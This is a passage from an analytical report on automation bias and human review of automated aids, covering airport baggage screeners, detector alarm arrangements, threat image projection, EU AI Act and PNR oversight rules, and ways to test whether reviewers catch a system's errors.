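In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. The failures affected behaviour more than the length of trouble-free use did.

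Checkpoint screeners see false alarms constantly but almost never find out about a miss, so experience gives them reason to doubt alarms but no reason to doubt the absence of one. A course with more false alarms would add little and might make them dismiss more true ones. A more useful course would show them misses, miscues, and true alarms on objects they would have judged harmless. Bahner and colleagues' experiment provides evidence only for showing misses, and no experiment described here has tested such a course on professional screeners.

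### Feedback from projected threats

Screeners get feedback in computer-based training, where they learn to recognise prohibited items in X-ray images. European rules require at least six hours of training and testing every six months. A study of 5,717 screeners over four years found that detection improved greatly up to about 50 hours of training, which would take more than four years at the minimum rate. According to Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, screeners typically do this training without an automated aid. The training should help them judge an object that an aid has marked, but it gives them no practice in deciding how much to trust the aid's marks.

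Threat image projection software records whether the screener reports each projected threat and gives feedback on the result during the job. Under European rules, many airports give extra training to screeners whose hit rate is too low, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

The hit rate is a one-sided measure because screeners can raise it by stopping more bags. It also depends on how convincing the projected images are. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the threat looked artificially inserted or because nobody would plausibly carry it that way. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for threats projected into bags.

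Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected threats. Even if they had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have found about 82% of the realistic ones, so the unrealistic images inflate the score only moderately. The detection rate for real threats may be different, since real threats may not look like even the realistic images. The scores are better suited to comparing screeners, and those who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test.

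Projection could also weaken the cry-wolf effect by making more alarms true, but only if the detector alarms on the projected threats. The table uses the detector from the 100,000-bag example, which has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding 2,900 projected threats to the 100 real ones raises prevalence from 0.1% to 3%.

| Situation | Alarmed bags with a threat | Unmarked bags with a threat |
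|---|---|---|
| No projected threats | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| Projected threats, detector alarms on them | 36% | 0.3% |
| Projected threats, detector does not alarm on them | 4.6% | 2.9% |

If the detector responds to projected threats as it does to real ones, the positive predictive value (PPV) rises to 36%, and screeners regularly see correct alarms. If it doesn't, the projected threats end up in unmarked bags or, by coincidence, in bags marked for something else. Screeners would then learn from their feedback that alarms are little help in finding threats. That would reward close attention to unmarked bags but worsen the cry-wolf effect.

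The 2022 study examined conventional single-view machines and did not test how a detector treats projected threats. A detector could mark them only if it analysed the image after the software had altered it; otherwise, the software would have to add the mark itself. An explosives detector would still leave projected guns and knives unmarked. If the prevalence of explosives on duty is 1–2%, as CASRA reports, the PPV could reach only about 15–27%, well below the 50% at which screeners start to accept most alarms.

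Projection has a second benefit that doesn't depend on the detector. Raising prevalence from 0.1% to 3% multiplies the odds of a threat by about 31, which shifts the ideal cut-off as much as if a miss were 31 times worse. Screeners who only try to be right as often as possible will therefore stop more of the bags that hold a real threat, but also search more bags unnecessarily. An airport could also learn how screeners use alarms by reporting hit rates separately for marked and unmarked threats.

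### Holding people answerable

Laboratory results on accountability are encouraging, but results from professionals are less so. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Neither the warning nor the practice with misses had as wide an effect.

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable, but the pilots' performance in simulated flights did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Burdick and colleagues had also stressed perceived accountability in 1996, in studies of two groups. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a manager could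 not produce the same result by announcing an inspection. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

The effect should also depend on what officers have to answer for. Customs inspectors in Madagascar who knew managers would review their work scanned more shipments but did not record more fraud. At ICE, only officers who override the tool have to give reasons, which favours deferring to it. Screeners answer for missed projected threats and, less formally, for long queues. To reward good judgement, an agency would have to examine both accepted and dismissed alerts and know which were right.

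### Do students exaggerate the problem?

Many of the experiments on automation bias used students or online workers, who have less skill than officers and less reason to care. In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Both groups looked for guns and knives in greyscale images, half of which contained one. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time, and could set it to mark the object, flag only the whole image, or stay off. The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published averages.

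| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Hit rate | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The aid improved the students' sensitivity but not the screeners', though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. It also made both groups more willing to report a weapon. On these estimates, the screeners found eight more of every 100 weapons and raised three more false alarms per 100 harmless bags, which would be a worthwhile trade-off at an airport.

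The screeners complied with 76% of alarms, compared with 58% for the students, and agreed with the aid on 96% of the images it cleared (their reliance), compared with 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experienced screeners judge an aid's reliability better. A simpler explanation is that the screeners were better at the task. The aid never missed a weapon, so every image it cleared was harmless. Judging by the groups that worked alone, screeners would have called about 94% of those images harmless without the aid, and students about 89%, which is close to the reliance measured in each group. Skill probably explains much of the gap in compliance too, since most alarms were for images that contained a weapon and the screeners recognised more weapons. The experiment also could not show whether professionals make fewer omission errors when the aid gives no alarm, because it never missed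 a weapon.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments in which people received AI advice. Nine had found automation bias and four had not. All four without it had tested experts on tasks like those they do at work. Of those that found it, five had used online workers with no stake in the task, and two had given experts an unfamiliar one. Three had tested experts on their own kind of task, and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, so the review seems to have miscounted.)

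Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that people without a stake in the result do not bother to check. Motivation is probably not the whole explanation, because a bonus for accuracy made no difference to online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures. Several experiments that found bias also asked for predictions, such as whether someone would reoffend, which are harder to check than statements about the present. With so few studies, these explanations are difficult to separate.

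Professional status alone offers little protection against automation bias. Fingerprint examiners favoured the candidate at the top of the list in their normal casework, and ordinary passport officers compared photographs no better than students. Being able to judge the case without the machine seems to help. Screeners have this ability for guns and knives, but students mostly lack it, so student experiments probably overstate how often screeners accept a wrong mark on an ordinary object. These experiments may also mislead readers about which failure matters most, because the screeners in Hügli and colleagues' experiments dismissed about half of the true alarms on difficult explosives.

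### Loss of skill

If officers detect errors through their own skill, an aid that lets this skill decay will gradually weaken the human check. The nearest evidence comes from process control, where Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that took over different amounts of a laboratory task. Participants had trouble returning to manual work only if they had used the most automated aid. The experiment was too short to show what happens over years, and screeners who inspect every image keep more of the task than those participants did.

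Checkpoint officers are probably most at risk of losing the skills they stop using. Screeners who see only images that set off a detector's alarm would lose practice in searching unmarked ones, and new recruits might never learn how. Officers can keep practicing by training without an aid and by searching for projected threats that the detector leaves unmarked. But projected threats can restore confidence in alarms only if the detector marks them. An airport could have the detector mark some projected threats and leave others unmarked, but the studies give no basis for choosing the proportion.

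## Which decisions are left to the officer and which to the machine

An airport can try to improve how its officers judge alarms, or take some of those judgements away from them. On-screen alarm resolution leaves the officer the most freedom. With an automated decision, the officer cannot dismiss alarms but still views every image and may stop a bag that has no alarm. With image on alarm only, the officer views only the alarmed images and may dismiss the alarms, while all other bags go back to their owners without anyone looking at them.

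The arrangements differ in which of the machine's errors a person can still correct, and in whether a person can spoil a correct result:

| Arrangement | After a false alarm | After a miss | After a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | Screener can clear the bag | Screener can find the item | Screener can wrongly dismiss it |
| Automated decision | Only secondary search can clear the bag | Screener can find the item | The alarm stands |
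| Image on alarm only | Screener can clear the bag | Nobody looks | Screener can wrongly dismiss it |

If an automated decision sends a bag with a miscue to secondary search, the officer there has to open it, because a test for traces of explosives will not reveal a knife. Under "image on alarm only", a miscue helps by chance, because nobody would otherwise have seen the image.

According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, many screening machines still leave the final decision to the screener, but newer detectors of explosives and other prohibited items can work fully automatically.

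### One hundred prohibited items

Suppose that 100 bags each contain a prohibited item and the machine flags 90 of them. Officers accept 80% of true alarms and find 60% of the prohibited items in the unflagged bags they view, and secondary search finds everything that reaches it. With on-screen alarm resolution, officers send 72 of the 90 flagged bags to search and find six of the other ten items, so 78 items are found. With an automated decision, all 90 flagged bags go to search and officers again find six of the other ten items, so 96 are found. With image on alarm only, officers see images of only the flagged bags, so 72 are found.

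If H is the machine's hit rate, a the share of true alarms that officers accept, and u the share of unflagged items they find, the shares caught are:

on-screen alarm resolution = Ha + (1 − H)u

automated decision = H + (1 − H)u

image on alarm only = Ha

The automated decision has a higher detection rate than on-screen resolution by H(1 − a), the share of items that the machine flags but officers would have dismissed. On-screen resolution has a higher detection rate than image on alarm by only (1 − H)u, the share that the machine misses but officers find without help.

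Officers who trust the machine may look less carefully at unmarked images. If they then find half as many unflagged items, the three arrangements catch 75, 93 and 72. Even if officers found no unflagged items, the automated decision would still catch 90, 12 more than on-screen resolution catches with attentive officers.

The table uses the 100,000-bag example, in which the detector alarms on 5,085 bags, to compare demands on officers' time. It assumes that officers dismiss 90% of false alarms and stop 3% of harmless bags that have no alarm, which is close to what screeners who viewed harder images did in the 2022 experiment. It also assumes that each image takes five seconds and each search takes five minutes.

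| Arrangement | Items caught | Caught if trust halves detection of unflagged items | Images viewed | Bags searched | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | 78 | 75 | 100,000 | 3,425 | 424 |
| Automated decision | 96 | 93 | 100,000 | 7,938 | 800 |
| Image on alarm only | 72 | 72 | 5,085 | 572 | 55 |

Image on alarm only is appealing because it catches almost as many items as on-screen resolution for about an eighth of the staff time. An airport could use some of the saved hours to go back to showing screeners the unmarked images. That would catch six more items and take about 62 hours per extra item, mostly for searching harmless bags that screeners had stopped by mistake. Searching every alarmed bag instead would catch 18 more items and take about 21 hours per extra item.

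If nobody viewed any images and every alarmed bag were searched, the airport would catch 90 items in 424 hours. With on-screen resolution, it would catch 78 in the same time. Officers who can dismiss alarms would have to accept more than 93% of the true ones to do better than having no officers at the screen, but the professional screeners in the 2022 experiment accepted only 46–58%.

All of this assumes that the machine looks for every kind of prohibited item. An airport that used image on alarm only with just an explosives detector would let nearly all guns and knives through. It would also need software that detects other weapons, which raises false alarms of its own. If the two detectors each independently alarmed on 5% of harmless bags, officers would have to view the images of almost 10% of those bags.

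### Automated decisions with professional screeners

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared on-screen alarm resolution, an automated decision and no automation. The two experiments involved professional screeners at two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with automated aids. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well without a detector, so the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack a bomb's other components. Screeners with less than a year in the job found considerably more of both with the detector.

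Screener and machine together detected the most when the decision was automated. Automated decisions also stopped slightly more harmless bags, but Hättenschwiler and colleagues judged the number acceptable in practice and recommended that airports consider them instead of on-screen resolution.

Part of this advantage arises because the arrangement prevents screeners from dismissing true alarms. The experiments could still have shown a disadvantage if screeners had stopped searching once the machine was making some of the decisions, but any loss from reduced searching must have been smaller than the gain from the alarms they could not dismiss.

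The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues tested only on-screen resolution, but its results allow an estimate for the other arrangements. The detector flagged 75% of the explosives. The table is based on the assumption that screeners would have judged each image the same way under any arrangement.

| Arrangement | Explosives caught, easier images | Harmless bags searched, easier images | Explosives caught, harder images | Harmless bags searched, harder images |
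|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | 54% | 9% | 39% | 4% |
| Automated decision | 85% | 18% | 80% | 13% |
| Image on alarm only | 44% | 1% | 35% | 1% |

Automating the decision helps much more here than in the example with 100 items, because these screeners dismissed far more true alarms. The estimates for unflagged explosives are rough, since each screener saw only four of them.

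Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers the detector's alarm to secondary search, because the detector found more of these explosives by itself than screeners found with its help. They also want screeners to keep viewing every image, since detectors miss some bombs that only a person can find.

An airport can follow this advice by instructing screeners to send on every alarmed bag or by having the equipment divert the bags automatically. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) presents these as alternatives, but they may not work equally well. Automatic diversion prevents screeners from dismissing alarms, whereas a screener who has only been told not to dismiss them can still do so when the queue is long, and will be right nearly every time.

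According to CASRA, most countries that use explosives detectors for cabin baggage already automate the decision, and only some use on-screen resolution. Many airports have therefore avoided the strong cry-wolf effect found in the 2020 and 2022 experiments. It would return under image on alarm only if screeners could dismiss the alarms.

Whether the additional searches are worthwhile depends on the item. In the 100,000-bag example, automating the decision leads to about 250 needless searches for each additional item caught. Few people would object to that if the item were a bomb, but many would if it were a pocketknife. An airport could therefore search every bag that sets off an explosives alarm, but let screeners check the image and decide whether to search when the alarm is for a gun or knife. Screeners recognise most guns and knives without help, but they often dismiss correct alarms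 for explosives. None of the experiments tested this arrangement.

### Queues and searches of innocent people

Secondary search has a limited capacity, and delays grow quickly as it fills up. If bags arrive at random and each search takes the same time S, the average wait before a search begins is:

wait = ρS / [2(1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of the searcher's time spent on searches. Suppose a lane screens 200 bags an hour and has one searcher, who takes five minutes per bag and can therefore search 12 an hour. If 3.4% of bags go to search, as with on-screen resolution in the example, passengers wait about three minutes. At 5% they wait more than 12 minutes, and at 6% the queue keeps growing. The automated decision sends 7.9% of bags to search, so this lane would need a second searcher.

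CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could test every bag that triggered an alarm for traces of explosives without extra staff or delays, if the detector alarmed on only about 5% of bags. But screeners also order searches of bags that did not trigger an alarm. In the estimate from the 2022 experiment, these extra searches raise the share of harmless bags searched from 10% to between 13% and 18%. Screeners at a real checkpoint would probably order fewer, because they can see the queue.

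A long queue could also make the searches worse. About 1.2% of the bags in secondary search would contain a prohibited item under the automated decision, compared with 2.3% under on-screen resolution. Searchers who find nothing in bag after bag may start to hurry, so the cry-wolf effect could shift from the officers at the screen to the searchers. The automated decision would still catch more prohibited items than on-screen resolution as long as its searches were at least 82% as effective.

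Better detectors would ease the problem more than faster searches would. If a detector kept its 90% hit rate but raised an alarm on only 1% of harmless bags, automating the decision would lead to 50 needless searches for each additional item found, instead of 250. According to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*, the US Department of Homeland Security paid for a set of 250 synthetic X-ray images in the hope of reducing false alarms and waiting times.

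Fairness matters as well as time. In the example, the automated decision leads to about 4,500 more searches of harmless bags than on-screen resolution does, and nearly 99% of the bags it sends to search are harmless. The burden may fall unevenly, because a detector that wrongly flags a particular harmless object as explosive will probably do so again. Somebody who has to travel with that object could have their bag searched on every trip, while a screener who recognised it could spare them. Testing the bag for traces is less intrusive than unpacking it, but works only for explosives alarms.

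Automatic follow-up is much harder to defend where a false alarm does more harm. If every alert in the London face-recognition trials had led automatically to a stop, police would also have tried to stop the 16 people flagged in alerts that officers dismissed.

### The bags that nobody sees

With image on alarm only, officers see only the images the machine flags, so they cannot catch the items it misses. The number of detections lost depends on how many items the machine misses and how many of those officers would have found. In the experiments with professional screeners, detection of unflagged explosives ranged from 18% to at least 60%. If the machine misses 10 items in 100, there are few left for officers to find, but if it misses 30, officers with a 60% detection rate would find 18 of them.

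The items that officers would have found may also be of a particular kind that the machine nearly always misses. Hardly anything of that kind would then be caught, even if the average loss were small. Screeners do not all have the same weaknesses as the machine, so keeping them at the screen offers some protection that a hit rate does not measure.

Image on alarm only could also improve the screeners' work. A screener who views 5,085 images instead of 100,000 can spend more time on each, and 1.8% of those images contain a prohibited item instead of 0.1%. Both changes might make screeners more likely to accept a true alarm. If they accepted 87% of true alarms instead of 80%, image on alarm only would catch as many items as on-screen resolution. But every image these screeners see has an alarm, and nearly all the alarms are false, which could worsen the cry-wolf effect.

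Authorities would also find it harder to learn what the machine misses. They could have officers view a random 5% of the unmarked images, but in the 100,000-bag example, two such samples of 4,746 images each would together contain only one missed item on average. Random checks might still deter people and keep screeners in practice, but measuring the machine's misses requires test items. Belgian customs faces much the same difficulty with goods not scheduled for inspection.

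### Approvals in Europe and a trial in Nashville

For several years, manufacturers have promoted "image on alarm only" screening. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* describes it as well proven from earlier deployments and soon to arrive at passenger checkpoints. The company's computed tomography scanners produce three-dimensional images, which allow software to assess a bag's contents more accurately.

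The European Commission (2023) allowed software to be used with explosives detection equipment to screen items carried by people other than passengers. Under the same rule, screeners are still expected to reject or rescreen anything they cannot resolve.

Smiths Detection (2024) announced that the Netherlands had approved its software that year, after tests by the Dutch research organisation TNO. SeeTrue, a competitor, received Dutch approval for its software in April 2025. In January 2026, SeeTrue reported that airports already using its software for image on alarm only had seen immediate gains in throughput. It did not name the airports, give any figures or mention how many prohibited items they caught.

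The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, tests such systems against a common standard. ECAC (2026) listed two that met the first level of that standard by July 2026, one from each company. Smiths Detection describes three planned levels, each with higher detection requirements. The public list identifies the software versions, scanners and trays, but gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate how many items an airport would miss.

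ECAC evaluates security equipment, but national authorities remain responsible for approving and certifying it, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. An ECAC listing makes equipment eligible for approval in the European Union. SeeTrue therefore overstated ECAC's role when it called its listing a certification. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) does the same, and also describes the Smiths system as approved for alarm-only screening.

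In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried "image on alarm only" at Nashville International Airport. SeeTrue (2026) announced the trial on June 16. The TSA worked with a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and used SeeTrue's software with a computed tomography scanner to screen passengers' belongings. The laboratory had selected the software in May 2023 and then begun evaluating it, and an earlier demonstration had taken place at the airport in Las Vegas.

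SeeTrue published no results from Nashville, and neither the TSA nor the department appears to have published an account of the trial. It is also unclear whether officers there skipped the unmarked images or whether somebody checked them as a precaution.

Three weeks later, SeeTrue announced that its software was TSA-certified and running in several lanes for pre-approved travellers at airports in World Cup host cities. The software shows its results on the operator's screen. SeeTrue did not claim that these lanes use image on alarm only. A certificate for detecting prohibited items would not by itself show that officers can safely stop looking at images that raise no alarm.

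A trial can measure throughput within days, but it takes much longer to show a drop in the detection rate. For an 80% chance of finding a drop from 78% to 72%, an airport would need about 800 test items under each arrangement. With fewer, a trial could easily show shorter queues and no statistically significant drop in detection, even if officers were catching fewer items.

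## Legal duties of human review and tests of whether it works

For many decisions about people, the law requires somebody to review a system's output before anyone acts on it. Most of these laws specify who must do the review and what powers the reviewer must have, but they seldom require evidence that the review catches errors.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in policing, migration and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system.

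Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest aim, since teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The article also addresses only excessive reliance on the output, not the dismissal of true alerts, which counts as using the power to override.

For remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer accepts 90% of correct matches and 40% of wrong ones, two reviewers who judge independently and must both agree will accept 81% of correct matches and 16% of wrong ones. The rule would then prevent many wrongful stops but also reject some correct matches. If the second reviewer follows the first, the figures stay at 90%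 and 40%.

Article 14 does not expressly require the second reviewer to work without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so legislators can waive it for officers whose mistakes may lead to an arrest. Passport gates fall outside the rule altogether because they only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

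None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

Baggage scanners come under separate aviation-security law. The AI Act's amendment to that law, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 102*, requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it adopts specifications and procedures for security equipment that uses AI. The amendment has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But it binds only the people who write the equipment rules and gives screeners and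 airports no new duties. Many customs risk scores probably also fall outside the high-risk rules, because a recital excludes systems for customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category.

### Passenger data and the review of matches

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive already requires human review of automated matches on airline passengers. Airlines send these records, which contain booking data, to a national unit. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and with preset criteria, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose. A person must review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

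The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives figures for the first two years. The last row follows from the other two.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of matches that survived review | about 16% | about 19% |

In 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 of every million passengers, and the reviewers passed on about 1,100 of those. They discarded about four in five matches, so they were not approving everything the software produced.

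These figures do not show that the reviewers discarded the right matches. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, an article by a network of digital-rights groups, describes five in six flagged people as falsely identified, which treats every discarded match as a software mistake. Some were mistakes, for example when a passenger shared a name with somebody on a watchlist. But the Commission also reports that some countries tell their units not to forward matches for offences the directive does not cover, so a reviewer may discard a match that identified the right person. A match that passes review may still be wrong.

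The share of passengers flagged more than doubled in a year, while the share of matches that reviewers passed on hardly changed. These percentages don't show whether the new matches were about as good as the old ones or reviewers had become used to passing on roughly one in six. The Commission also described individual successes, such as the arrest of a fugitive as he landed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, replied in a letter that a few cases are weak evidence about a system that processes data on this scale.

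In 2022, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, made human review central to the legality of the whole scheme. A Belgian human-rights group had challenged the national law implementing the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court noted that the automated stage has a "fairly substantial margin of error" because it uses unverified data and preset criteria. It upheld the directive but read strict limits into it. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the system's suitability depends essentially on whether the human review works properly.

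Countries must therefore give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. The Court also barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because reviewers might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged somebody, which would make their review pointless.

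The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) states that the unit must not pass a match on if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion. The reviewer therefore needs grounds to agree with the software, whereas ICE officers have to justify disagreeing with it.

This review protects people only from wrong alerts. As with "image on alarm only" at airports, nobody examines cases the software has not flagged. The Court also set no maximum error rate for reviewers and did not require anyone to measure how often they make mistakes.

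### American and British rules

In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, governs how federal agencies use AI outside national security systems. It defines a system as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, train and assess its operators, provide human oversight, and offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The duty to assess operators comes closer than anything in Article 14 to testing whether human review works, but the memorandum sets no standard for operators to meet.

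Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. When the police make such a decision and it significantly affects someone, they generally have to inform that person and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The police can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

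The rules on automated decisions therefore still apply when an officer approves every output unread. The Court of Justice reached a similar result for the EU in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under either approach, a court would need to know how much the officers relied on the output, and an agency that has never tested this can offer little evidence beyond its written procedures.

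### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. The promise of human oversight still makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that would look unacceptable on its own. When the tool makes a mistake, the blame tends to fall on the officer rather than the people who built or chose it.

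An earlier experiment found a problem that getting better at spotting errors would not solve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) separated estimating a risk from deciding how much that risk should count against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how much weight the risk is given.

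Green and Chen tested this online with 2,140 lay participants. The scores made participants' risk estimates more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk in their decisions. In simulated bail cases, participants became more sensitive to differences in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In simulated decisions on government home-improvement loans, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. In terms of the ideal officer, seeing a score can change k, the number of needless interventions a person treats as equal to one miss. An officer could therefore recognise every wrong score and still detain more people.

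Green and Chen acknowledge that laypeople in an experiment do not represent experts who make real decisions. They expect some similarity between the two groups because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople.

### Whether the objection defeats human review

People's ability to catch an algorithm's errors varies so much between tasks that an agency has to measure it for its own task. Child-abuse hotline workers corrected many of their tool's errors, so it is too strong to say that people in general cannot do this. Passport officers, however, did no better than untrained people at picking a face from a list.

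Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to show that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. The agency should then submit that evidence to public review. His remaining disagreement with defenders of current laws is about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would make the agency wait, whereas they would let it go ahead with a reviewer in place. The harm from waiting differs from case to case. Screeners who have no explosives detector miss bombs that the machine would have marked. It is much less clear that anyone is worse off when officers have no detention score and decide from the file, as they did before.

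Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to have a person decide. A named official can be held to account, unlike software. An official can also give reasons, which the person affected can dispute. The Court of Justice relied on this second point in the passenger-data case. It required that people be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court, and that the court hearing the case be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision.

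This reply has merit, but a test is still needed. A reviewer who approved a match without examining it has no reasons to give except the match. It is also unfair to hold officers responsible for errors they had no time, information or authority to correct. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The right to contest a decision supports a careful appeal afterwards at least as much as it supports a quick check at the screen. Nobody appeals against a search that did not happen, so this right does not help to correct omission errors.

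### Testing with known errors

An agency can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. Airports already do this with projected images of threats. To test whether officers defer to alerts, the agency must also control which cases carry one, so that both threats and harmless cases appear with and without an alert. Officers should not know which cases are tests, and somebody must stop each test before it leads to a search, a missed flight or an arrest.

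As a baseline, the agency should also show the same cases, without any system, to other officers chosen at random. The invented results below, for 200 threats and 200 harmless cases, show how the comparison works.

| Test cases | Stopped by officers without the system | Stopped by officers with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 160 threats with an alert | 116 | 136 |
| 40 threats without an alert | 24 | 14 |
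| 20 harmless cases with an alert | 5 | 10 |
| 180 harmless cases without an alert | 25 | 18 |

Officers working alone stop 140 threats and 30 harmless cases. With the system, they stop 150 threats and 28 harmless cases, so the agency could truthfully say that the system improved both results. But the system by itself flags 160 threats and 20 harmless cases. The officers' review makes both results worse than the system's own, so it has failed as a safeguard against the system's errors.

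The rows show that officers dismiss 24 true alerts, miss ten threats because the system did not flag them, and make five extra needless stops because of its wrong alerts. A test limited to wrong alerts would not detect the dismissed true alerts, which are the largest group of errors, and a single accuracy figure would not show any of the three separately.

The results of a test depend on which errors the agency plants. In a face search, the wrong candidate should be somebody a real search has returned, because officers would easily reject a randomly chosen face. In a passenger-data unit, testers could create a fictional booking with a name and date of birth close to those of a wanted person. Detention decisions are harder to test, since nobody should put a false recommendation into a real person's file. Officers could instead judge closed cases with altered scores, but they would know it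 was a test and might take more care than usual.

Adding errors can also change the behaviour that the agency wants to measure. The London police reported only ten false alerts in a year of live face recognition. If testers added 60, officers would see seven times as many false alerts and would probably become more watchful. A short test would then overstate how watchful officers normally are. Permanent testing would avoid this problem because officers would stay more watchful for as long as it continued.

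### Why an override rate proves little

Override rates are much cheaper to collect than test results, and agencies often cite them as evidence that officers are, or are not, thinking for themselves. For any set of alerts:

override rate = (1 − PPV) × share of wrong alerts rejected + PPV × share of true alerts rejected

The agency observes only the override rate. Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 alerts and override 2% of them. In the first, the system is right 98% of the time, and officers reject all 20 wrong alerts and no others. In the second, the system is right 60% of the time, and officers reject one alert in 50 without looking, so they accept about 392 of the 400 wrong alerts. A low override rate can therefore occur with an excellent system and attentive officers, or with a poor system and no real check.

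A high rejection rate is no easier to interpret. The passenger-data reviewers rejected 81% of matches in 2019. If they made no mistakes, 19% of the matches deserved to go further. But reviewers who rejected about four in five matches at random would have produced a similar rate, regardless of the quality of the matches.

The override rate becomes useful once an agency knows from another source what share of alerts are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). If a system is right on 90% of 1,000 alerts and officers override 20, they have caught at most 20 of the 100 wrong alerts, and fewer if any of those overrides were mistaken. The agency also has good reason to investigate if an update makes the system less accurate and officers override no more often than before.

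### How many errors to add

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that officers reliably catch wrong alerts. If officers miss a share p of wrong alerts, and the test results are independent, the probability that they catch all 60 in a test is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, officers with a perfect score may still miss almost one wrong alert in 20. At that rate, an agency that receives 10,000 wrong alerts a year could be acting on nearly 500 of them.

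When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure raises it considerably:

| Errors in the test | Upper limit if officers catch all | Upper limit if officers miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
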